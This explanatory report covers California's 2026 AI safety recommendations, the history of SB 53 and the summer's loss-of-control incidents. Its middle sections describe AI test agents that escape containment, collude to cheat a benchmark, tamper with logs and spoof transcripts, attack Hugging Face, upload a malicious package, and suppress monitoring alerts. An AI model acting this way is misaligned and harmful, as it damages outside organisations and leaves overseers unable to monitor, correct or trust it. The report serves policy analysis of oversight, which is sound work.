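# California's November 2026 AI safety recommendations: state standards, independent oversight, emergency shutdown and a cap on self-improving AI

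## How California came to write the recommendations

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* is a report by the California Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the report in September 2026 and published it on 18 November, and four outside experts advised the agency on it. It recommends that the state, rather than each company, set baseline safety standards for AI developers, and that companies submit to independent testing while they train, develop and deploy their models. Companies would also have to report more kinds of safety incident and keep verified procedures for shutting a model down. State officials would gain new powers to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement (RSI), which *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*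 (2026) defines as a model being able to design its own replacement with no human taking part. The recommendations are not law. Newsom released them in Washington, D.C., according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), and asked Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum.

### The models in question

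Most of the argument is about frontier models, general-purpose AI models that developers train with computing power at or near the largest scale in use. Lawmakers in Sacramento had earlier spent much of their time on automated decision systems, relatively simple tools that use past data to make one sort of prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, for one sort of decision. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's background paper for legislators, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), contrasts the two. The same frontier model can write software, answer a medical question and operate a web browser, which makes it hard to list in advance the ways it might do harm.

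To train such a model, a developer starts with a network of many billions of adjustable numbers and runs huge amounts of text and other data through it. After each wrong prediction, a program adjusts the numbers so that the next prediction is slightly better. In later rounds, the developer rewards useful answers and finished tasks. The final numbers, called weights, are for practical purposes the model, because anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run it. Even if a developer switches off its own servers, it cannot recall weights it has published or that a thief has copied.

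Deployment means making a model available to people outside the company. Before release, and sometimes instead of it, the developer's own staff and systems use the model for coding, testing or research. A rule that takes effect only at release does not cover this internal use. California's existing law partly covers it. According to the legislative digest reproduced by the law firm Sidley, developers must give the state assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the law keeps those assessments out of public records. The November recommendations would also extend independent testing back through training.

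### From a veto to a transparency law

In 2024 the Legislature passed SB 1047, a tougher bill than anything California has since enacted on frontier AI, and Newsom vetoed it. The bill, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of large models, and the firms that supply their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, with oversight from a new state Board of Frontier Models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to send their safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, and be able to turn off models under their control.

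In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, issued on 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected first that the bill covered models based on their cost and the amount of computation needed to develop them. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he argued, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security." He also faulted the bill for ignoring how people used a system. A large model doing something trivial would have faced the same stringent standards as one making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. Finally, he wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading, and he pointed to guidance that the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was preparing.

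In his veto message, Newsom disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. He wrote that the state cannot wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress does nothing. Senator Wiener criticized the veto in a post that Legal Dive quoted, writing that it left AI companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers."

These objections require different responses: a broader law to cover small models, a lighter one to spare trivial uses, and study before any law to provide evidence. Newsom started with the study. According to CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, he formed an expert group as he vetoed the bill, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, and its March 2025 draft drew praise. The group was led by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and two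 computer scientists, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley.

The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), appeared in June. It drew on empirical research, historical analysis, and modeling and simulation, much the kind of evidence Newsom had found missing in SB 1047. The Governor of California (2025) thanked the experts in an accompanying release and promised to keep nurturing the technology with Californians' safety in mind.

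The group's best-known principle was "trust but verify." Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out how it works. The companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own ways of managing risk and has them disclose the evidence behind those choices. Public bodies then get the means to check what the companies have claimed. The purpose is to escape what the study calls an evidence dilemma: a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, and one that waits may leave the public exposed. A law that forces information into the open should make the next law better. (Cuéllar belonged to the study's writing group and has since joined the AI company Anthropic, so this is partly an account of the principle by one of the people who framed it.)

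SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, put the principle into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). While the bill was before the legislature, staff of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "light-touch" and noted that it set no particular standards for the companies' plans.

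The legislative process weakened SB 53's provisions for verification more than those based on trust. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but that requirement was gone by September 2025. According to a later analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, this was one of several cuts meant to address opposition. Another cut removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology sends the Legislature a yearly report with suggestions.

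SB 53 also did not meet Newsom's first objection to SB 1047. It too selects models by computing power, and it adds a revenue test that exempts smaller companies from its heavier duties. In the law's findings, legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary (*California SB 53*, 2025, in the text kept by the legal database AGORA). The main change since 2024 was a lighter burden on companies, which have to explain themselves under SB 53 but would have had to answer to a board and an attorney general under SB 1047.

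On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills that brought back independent checking as an option. Under SB 813, the state will designate independent verification organizations to assess AI models for risk, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents SB 813 as one of the 2025 group's main recommendations turned into law, and also calls the framework voluntary. Companies could already hire outside testers, as CIO Dive pointed out, and the new laws concern which testers count as qualified and independent.

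### Executive Order N-9-26

On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the audit laws, Governor Newsom sought further measures in *Executive Order N-9-26*. Its preamble gives his reasons. People had apparently tried to use AI products to create bioweapons. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies, sometimes for months before anyone noticed. Members of the public and some company leaders were calling for slower development and stricter regulation. According to Newsom, the federal government was not going to act.

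Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that the agents came from OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher had just quit Anthropic with a warning that the technology could "kill all humans," and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown, an idea that Trump dismissed as a conspiracy. Kuang also noted that some of what Newsom now wanted studied had been in the bill he vetoed.

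Newsom's reversal is less abrupt than it looks, because in 2024 he had asked for empirical evidence of danger, and by September 2026 he had some. The incidents show that a problem exists, but not that auditors in a laboratory or a shutdown switch would have prevented it. The order left that question open and asked the Government Operations Agency to address the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of changes to state law. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* noted on the day of the order that it did not itself require anyone to build a switch.

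The order sets three deadlines, the first for new policy and the other two to speed up existing laws. By 16 November 2026, the agency had to send Newsom its recommendations after consulting national experts and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives AI incident reports under SB 53. By 1 May 2027, it must post the criteria and procedures for verification organizations to apply for designation under SB 813. By 1 December 2027, it must have the AB 1405 auditor registry in place, thirteen months before the statute's deadline of 1 January 2029, according to the bill digest on CalMatters' legislative site.

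For the recommendations, Newsom listed four possible changes to the law. They appear here beside the agency's proposals, as the governor's office summarized them in November.

| What Newsom asked the agency to study | What the agency recommends |
|---|---|
| Verification organizations onsite in the labs of all large frontier developers, for periodic audits and evaluations | Mandatory independent testing and verification through all stages of training, development and deployment |
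| Independent verification of companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, under standards that a verification organization judges adequate | Baseline standards that the state sets and that all AI companies must follow |
| A "kill switch" for frontier models, with a verification organization checking continually that it works | Verified risk-containment protocols for shutting a model down, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
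| A wider definition of critical safety incident, to take in loss-of-control incidents like the recent ones | Expanded safety incident reporting |
| No question on this subject | Power to cap the development and use of RSI, and transparency into RSI and automated AI research |

The proposal on incident reporting directly answers the question. The testing proposal more or less does too, although the governor's summary leaves out whether the testers would work inside the labs. Newsom had imagined private verification organizations judging which standards were good enough, but the agency would have the state set them. The kill switch proposal would also shift a decision to the state. A company required to build a switch could still decide when to use it, so giving the state the power to order its use is a considerable addition.

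The proposals also appear to cover more companies. Newsom asked about frontier developers, while the Governor of California's November release promises baseline standards for "all AI developers." That would partly address his earlier complaint about laws that apply only to the biggest models.

The RSI cap falls outside the four subjects Newsom named, but his order left room for it by asking for recommendations on "at least" those four. Its preamble mentions the calls to pace AI development, but the order never refers to RSI or automated AI research. Eight days before the November release, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues had already named RSI as a challenge that California would need to respond to beyond SB 53. They defined it slightly differently, as the point at which AI fully automates AI research and development, which could lead to an "intelligence explosion," or runaway growth in capability.

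"Trust but verify" does not easily justify a cap on self-improving AI. Under that principle, a company decides what to build and how to build it safely, and the state checks. Even compulsory audits are consistent with this. State-set standards fit less well, because officials would decide part of what safety requires, and with a cap they would also decide how far a line of research may go. The governor's office describes the recommendations as building on the existing framework, which is fair for the testing and reporting proposals. But the cap is a different kind of regulation, and the 2025 report offers little support for it.

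### The four advisers

Newsom named the outside experts on 23 September, five days after the order. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) gives their backgrounds:

- Jason Goldman sits on the board of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity. He was the White House's first Chief Digital Officer, and he led product work at Google and Twitter in their early days.
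- Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and on the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI. She is also on the faculty of the Vector Institute, an AI research center.
- Alondra Nelson is a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, where she directs the Science, Technology, and Social Values Lab. She is a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.
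- Rob Reich is a Stanford professor who studies the governance of frontier science and technology. He was a senior advisor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the body whose guidance Newsom had cited in his veto.

The four advisers have more experience governing technology than building frontier models, which matters a little because their assignment was to judge technical feasibility. Newsom's office said they would consult leading technical researchers. They also had only 54 days before the agency's deadline, while the 2025 group had taken around nine months and published a draft along the way.

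The four advisers were also sympathetic to the work from the start. Nelson said on appointment that the order asked "exactly the right questions," and Goldman praised it for taking on the hardest ones. In November, Reich said in a statement carried by Newsroom America that a frontier developer's cafeteria gets more oversight than its models do. The advisers' support for the recommendations is therefore not independent confirmation of them. The agency wrote the report with advice from the four.

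### What legal force the report has

The report is advice from an agency to a governor and has no legal force, so what happened on 18 November gave developers no new duties. The order behind the report also states that it creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the state.

Almost everything in the recommendations needs a statute. A California agency can bind private companies only where the Legislature has authorized it to, and the Legislature has granted little such power over frontier AI. SB 53 itself defines a critical safety incident, so only legislators can widen the definition. The Legislature did not even let agencies change by regulation which developers the law covers. SB 53 also contains no emergency power. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized this omission in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The group noted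 in the same brief that California's Legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year and could probably update the law when necessary, which is much harder for Congress. Compulsory testing also needs a statute, because SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verification organization.

The Government Operations Agency can prepare now by writing the criteria for verification organizations and building the auditor registry. If the Legislature later makes testing compulsory and relies on SB 813's organizations, those criteria will largely determine who does the testing. The state can also set conditions on the AI it buys, as Newsom did in a separate order in March 2026, but those conditions apply only to companies that want to sell to the state.

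New legislation would take time even if everyone supported it. *SB 813* (2026), from the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, explains that California bills usually take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, unless they carry an urgency clause or set their own date. On that schedule, a bill signed in 2027 would give the state emergency shutdown authority in January 2028. Newsom had floated a faster route in September, a special legislative session, and Kuang reported that the recommendations could serve as the basis for it.

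Newsom will probably not be the governor who signs any resulting legislation. His term ends in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Becerra does not have to follow the report. The executive order stays in force until a governor amends or rescinds it, and both of its remaining deadlines fall in Becerra's first year. If he rescinded the order, SB 813 and AB 1405 would still bind the agency, but the auditor registry would go back to its statutory date of 2029.

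## The 2026 loss-of-control incidents and what companies must report

Over the summer, AI agents from several companies escaped from tests and got into other organizations' computers. SB 53 did not require the companies to report these events to the state because its definition of a critical safety incident did not cover them, so in September Newsom asked for a wider definition.

### The attack on Hugging Face

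The largest case began while OpenAI was running experimental models through ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Hundreds of agents that should have stayed in an isolated environment attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

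On 21 July, OpenAI announced the attack, and it later let in three outside investigators. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reprints the start of their report.

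*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, had been using a shared message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Within four hours they had a universal cheat for the benchmark. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. METR counted more than 70,000 messages on the board and 700 agents in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a company blog summary. The agents targeted Hugging Face to improve their test scores, either by learning how the scorer worked, as the investigators concluded, or by getting the answers, as Hugging Face thought.

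noze also reports that 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, which matters a good deal for incident reporting. A company that relies on such records may give the state a false account without knowing it.

METR took no payment for the work, but OpenAI decided which week to treat as the incident. OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

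### Anthropic, Meta and the longer list

Constantin reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

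METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In November, the Governor of California also cited "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from testing and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Neither count separates cases where an agent left its test environment but stayed on its developer's network from the more serious cases where an agent broke into another company.

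According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, people outside the companies learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers and from disclosures by AI firms, hacked companies and government testers. The brief does not list mandatory reports to a state among these sources.

### What SB 53 counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the text of the law, defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

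- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
- A loss of control over a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The event does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

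The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

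All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only large frontier developers can be fined for failing to do so. A developer must send the report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must give the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use of the model.

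Members of the public can also file reports through the portal on Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must send the governor and the Legislature a yearly summary without company names. The summary covers only critical safety incidents, so the first one may omit the best-known AI failures of 2026.

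The 15 days run from when the company discovers the incident, although the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as counting from the incident. The enacted wording favors companies with weak monitoring, because they discover incidents later and can therefore report them later. In July, the victim noticed the incident before the developer did.

Even if SB 53 had covered the Hugging Face attack, the state might not have heard of it sooner. OpenAI announced it 14 days after the start of the week that METR examined, so a 15-day reporting deadline could not yet have passed. A broader law might have made more difference to the earlier breakouts, if OpenAI had noticed them.

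### Two incidents, clause by clause

California officials concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In early October, OpenAI reported a second incident, in which agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The table applies the law's four clauses to both incidents, assuming that the agents in the second did disable monitoring and were not merely able to.

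| Clause in SB 53 | Hugging Face attack | Disabled monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of weights, causing injury | No known injury, so not reportable | No known injury, so not reportable |
| Harm from a materialized catastrophic risk | An unsupervised cyberattack, but with known damage far below the threshold | No known harm of this kind |
| Loss of control, causing injury | Loss of control, but no known injury | Possible loss of control, but no known injury |
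| Deception that subverts the developer's controls | Arguable | Arguable, and somewhat stronger |

On the natural reading, a company reports under the catastrophe clause only after a catastrophe, because the law defines the risk by the number of casualties or the amount of damage. Someone could argue that the risk materialized once an unsupervised model launched a cyberattack, and that the harm was the access Hugging Face reported to five customer datasets, but that reading is strained.

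The deception clause was harder for officials to apply. The agents tried to fool the scorer and tamper with logs, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI. They did so during an evaluation, but the law exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and ExploitGym tests hacking. The remaining question is whether the deception "materially increased catastrophic risk," a phrase for which the law sets no numerical threshold. OpenAI could argue that cheating on a benchmark is far less serious than causing a billion dollars of damage. The state could answer that the risk had increased because hundreds of agents had hacked another company for days before their developer knew.

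In the monitoring case, the agents were working inside the company, so the evaluation exemption probably does not apply. Suppressing alerts plainly subverts monitoring, but it would still matter whether the agents meant to deceive anyone or only switched off something that got in the way of a task, and whether the risk of catastrophe rose. Even so, this incident comes closer to the legal definition than the long attack on another company, though it had no known outside victim.

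Whether a model has been released matters less than the debate suggests. OpenAI wants SB 53 extended to models in training or evaluation, but the law's incident definition does not require that a model be on the market, and the report form includes a question about internal use. An unfinished model might still fall outside the law if its training had not yet used the 10^26 computing operations that make it a frontier model. The injury and damage requirements did more than release status to exclude the July attack from the reporting rules.

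### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November, two days before the governor released the recommendations, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He relied on laws older than SB 53, including California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. He also asked the court to end a public nuisance.

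The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI puts protections on the models it releases but omits or removes them during experiments, while assuring the public that those experiments are strictly controlled. The complaint also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other parties' resources. The state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." It makes these allegations on information and belief and still has to prove them.

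OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 cases during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), which describes the complaint. On 7 December, Bonta cited 79 incidents, in addition to the summer's breaches, that involved lost control of models or access to outside networks, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

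Anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents. Many of the undisclosed ones may have been minor, so the gap does not prove that the company hid anything serious. The attorney general announced his investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. SB 53 alone would have given the state no clear right to a report on any of the incidents unless someone had been hurt or the deception clause applied.

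OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He also said it would keep working with the attorney general's office on safety standards for the whole industry. The breakouts at Anthropic and Meta support his point that the problem is widespread, but they do little to rebut the claim that OpenAI's assurances to the public were deceptive.

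The state wants restitution, court orders to stop the alleged practices, and the surrender of any profits from them. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for instance by misleading statements, but the court orders and the loss of profits are probably the larger threat. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency from the company after the breach.

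### What the recommendation would change

The governor's release gives the recommendation only as "Expand safety incident reporting." It does not specify which events companies would have to report, which companies the change would cover or how soon reports would be due.

Newsom's executive order called for recommendations on updating the definition to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents," covering those that large frontier developers had recently reported. A definition that left out the Hugging Face attack would therefore not meet the request. But "a range" doesn't specify how much less serious than that attack an incident could be and still require a report. Legislators would also have to define loss of control, since SB 53 uses the term without defining it.

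In August, OpenAI became the first major AI lab to propose changes to a law it had once opposed. Constantin reported that the proposal would require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. Because of the word "could", the proposal would cover some near misses. But it would not cover the disabled monitoring, because the agents acted against OpenAI rather than a third party, and it might not cover a malicious package that compromised no confidential information.

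GovAI's brief, published the day Newsom signed the order, goes much further. It recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, and of incidents in training, evaluation and internal use. Sufficiently serious cases would get an independent investigation. Developers would have to preserve specified data and plan how to fix what failed. Governments would test a safe harbor, a promise of lenient treatment for companies that report early and candidly.

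The expert report that Newsom commissioned in 2024 had already recommended tracking near misses as well as real-world failures, according to *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips. SB 53 itself also contains a wider definition of a critical safety incident. In its whistleblower chapter, the clause on stolen weights covers property damage as well as injury, so a theft that damaged only property could count as an incident there but not under the reporting rules.

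### Where to draw the line

Any wider definition would increase the number of reports. The Office of Emergency Services could probably read 80 a year from a company of OpenAI's size, but a law that covered every agent that disobeyed an instruction might produce thousands, most of them trivial. Legislators would also have to decide what counts as one incident, since 700 agents attacking the same platform could be one report or 700. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the study, has since joined the office that will do the triage.

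Because the duty to report begins when a company discovers an incident, a company that watches its agents closely will find more incidents, file more reports and look worse than a careless competitor. This may be a bigger problem than the volume of reports. Detailed reports of security failures would also be useful to thieves, which is one reason SB 53 keeps them out of public records.

Aviation deals with the same trade-off by using two kinds of report. U.S. aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt. Pilots and other staff can report lesser errors and close calls to a confidential system run by NASA, and aviation regulators generally cannot use those reports to punish them. This keeps the mandatory list fairly short while still letting investigators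 hear about small failures.

California could copy much of this. Confidentiality would be harder to protect, because it is easier to identify one of a handful of AI developers than one of thousands of pilots. Investigators' access also differs. One reader commenting on METR's report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong criticized OpenAI's restrictive terms and suggested that the law should force companies to accept investigations once an incident is severe enough. METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

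It would be better to base mandatory reporting on where an agent's actions take effect than on where they began. The deception clause's exemption makes sense for a test that stays contained, because a company should not hesitate to find out whether its model will deceive it. Once an agent reaches someone else's system, it hardly matters to the owner that the agent was treating the task as a test. Under this rule, the Hugging Face attack and all four of Anthropic's incidents would be reportable, whether or not anyone was hurt. The disabled monitoring would not be reportable, so the deception clause would have to stay, preferably with a clearer threshold.

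Developers could record escapes that never leave their own systems in a periodic log. Large frontier developers already send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months, and could include the log with them. The state would then see a pattern of escapes building up without treating each one as urgent.

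The reporting deadlines also need attention. Even if the law covered an agent's attack on another company, the deadline would be 15 days unless the attack endangered someone's life. The Hugging Face attack was over in less than three days. If the state also gains the power to order an immediate shutdown, it will need to hear about an attack in progress within hours.

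## State-set safety standards in place of company-written ones

SB 53 lets developers choose their own safeguards. The state can learn from incident reports that a developer's safeguards failed, but it has little say over what they should have been. The agency's proposed baseline standards would give the state part of that choice.

### What companies have to write down

Each large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and follow it. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists several of the required topics. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it uses outside parties to assess those risks and its safeguards, how it draws on national and international standards, and how it protects unreleased model weights.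 It must also cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. It can change it at any time, but must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law sets no test for whether the justification is good enough.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the report includes the model's intended uses, the results of risk assessments, and whether outside evaluators took part. Only large frontier developers have to include the risk assessments. They can release a model that no outsider has tested, as long as they disclose this in the report.

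A company may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the full text for five years. The public cannot see the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services.

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

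The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct. That law is little help if the danger comes from something the company's framework allows, because it may be legal.

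Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and only from large frontier developers. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. A developer can incur one by failing to publish a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. A large frontier developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue.

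### Binding promises, voluntary content

The company decides which capabilities are dangerous, how capable a model can become before it needs extra protection, and what that protection should be. The law then requires the company to follow the standards it wrote.

Suppose one company's framework promises outside testers two months with every new model, while a competitor's promises only an internal review. The first company breaks the law if it gives its testers six weeks, while the competitor can comply without any outside testing. A lawyer would therefore probably advise the first company to promise less.

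The website TensorFeed reports that each major lab now keeps two safety documents, a voluntary policy that it can revise whenever it likes and a compliance framework written for the statute. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as the voluntary document. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with a Frontier Governance Framework, alongside its Preparedness Framework.

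A company may reasonably put a new safety practice only in its voluntary policy, so that it can try the practice without risking a fine if it has to drop it. But the state may then be unable to enforce that promise unless the company has misled people about catastrophic risk.

A company that writes its own safety rules can also usually interpret ambiguous wording in its favor. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capabilities as high, and the group argued that the company's own rules therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and it called the existing wording ambiguous.

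The law also provides no systematic way to check compliance, as Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quoted Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough."

### The first year of SB 53

In their November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step" and expect more legislation. They identify how detailed the frameworks should be as one of the choices that will matter for years. A framework that promises "appropriate" security would give the attorney general little to enforce, while one that specifies every control could become a guide for attackers.

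Most of their advice is about getting better evidence. They want California to strengthen the organizations that evaluate models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They note that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, so California's early choices may spread.

Company safety policies already had much in common before SB 53 made any of them compulsory. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. All 12 cover accountability and how the policy will change over time. All except those of Cohere, xAI and Nvidia cover how often the company evaluates its models. Most also describe capability levels that would create severe risk and require stronger safeguards.

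These similarities are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Two companies can both have a threshold for help with biological weapons, but one can set it so high that no model will reach it for years. METR's comparison also includes companies such as South Korea's Naver and the United Arab Emirates' G42, so it is not a survey of filings under SB 53.

It is harder to tell how much the state has learned from the filings. The confidential summaries of internal risk might have mentioned agents escaping from tests, but outsiders can't check. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Moses (2026) argues that companies' risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information, such as rogue agents. Moses was just beginning to research the subject and gave no systematic comparison, so this is more an opinion than a finding, though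 it fits the gap between the incidents OpenAI disclosed and those it later acknowledged to investigators.

Enforcement has not tested SB 53 much either. The state's biggest AI case of the year, Bonta's suit against OpenAI, relies on older laws. The first annual official review is not due until 2027 (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*).

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) was harsher. It scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment, concluding that the law provides "disclosure of intent" where the principles call for verified compliance. The analysis is right about the law's text, but it appeared in January, when the law had been in force for less than two weeks, so it does not assess the results.

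### What the agency recommends

According to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026), the baseline standards cover safety and security. The Governor of California's release pairs them with independent testing that starts during training, which suggests the standards would apply before a model reaches the public.

The governor's summary does not specify which body would write the standards, how that body would update them, or which risks they would cover. It also does not specify whether the standards would require particular safeguards or only set the result a company has to achieve.

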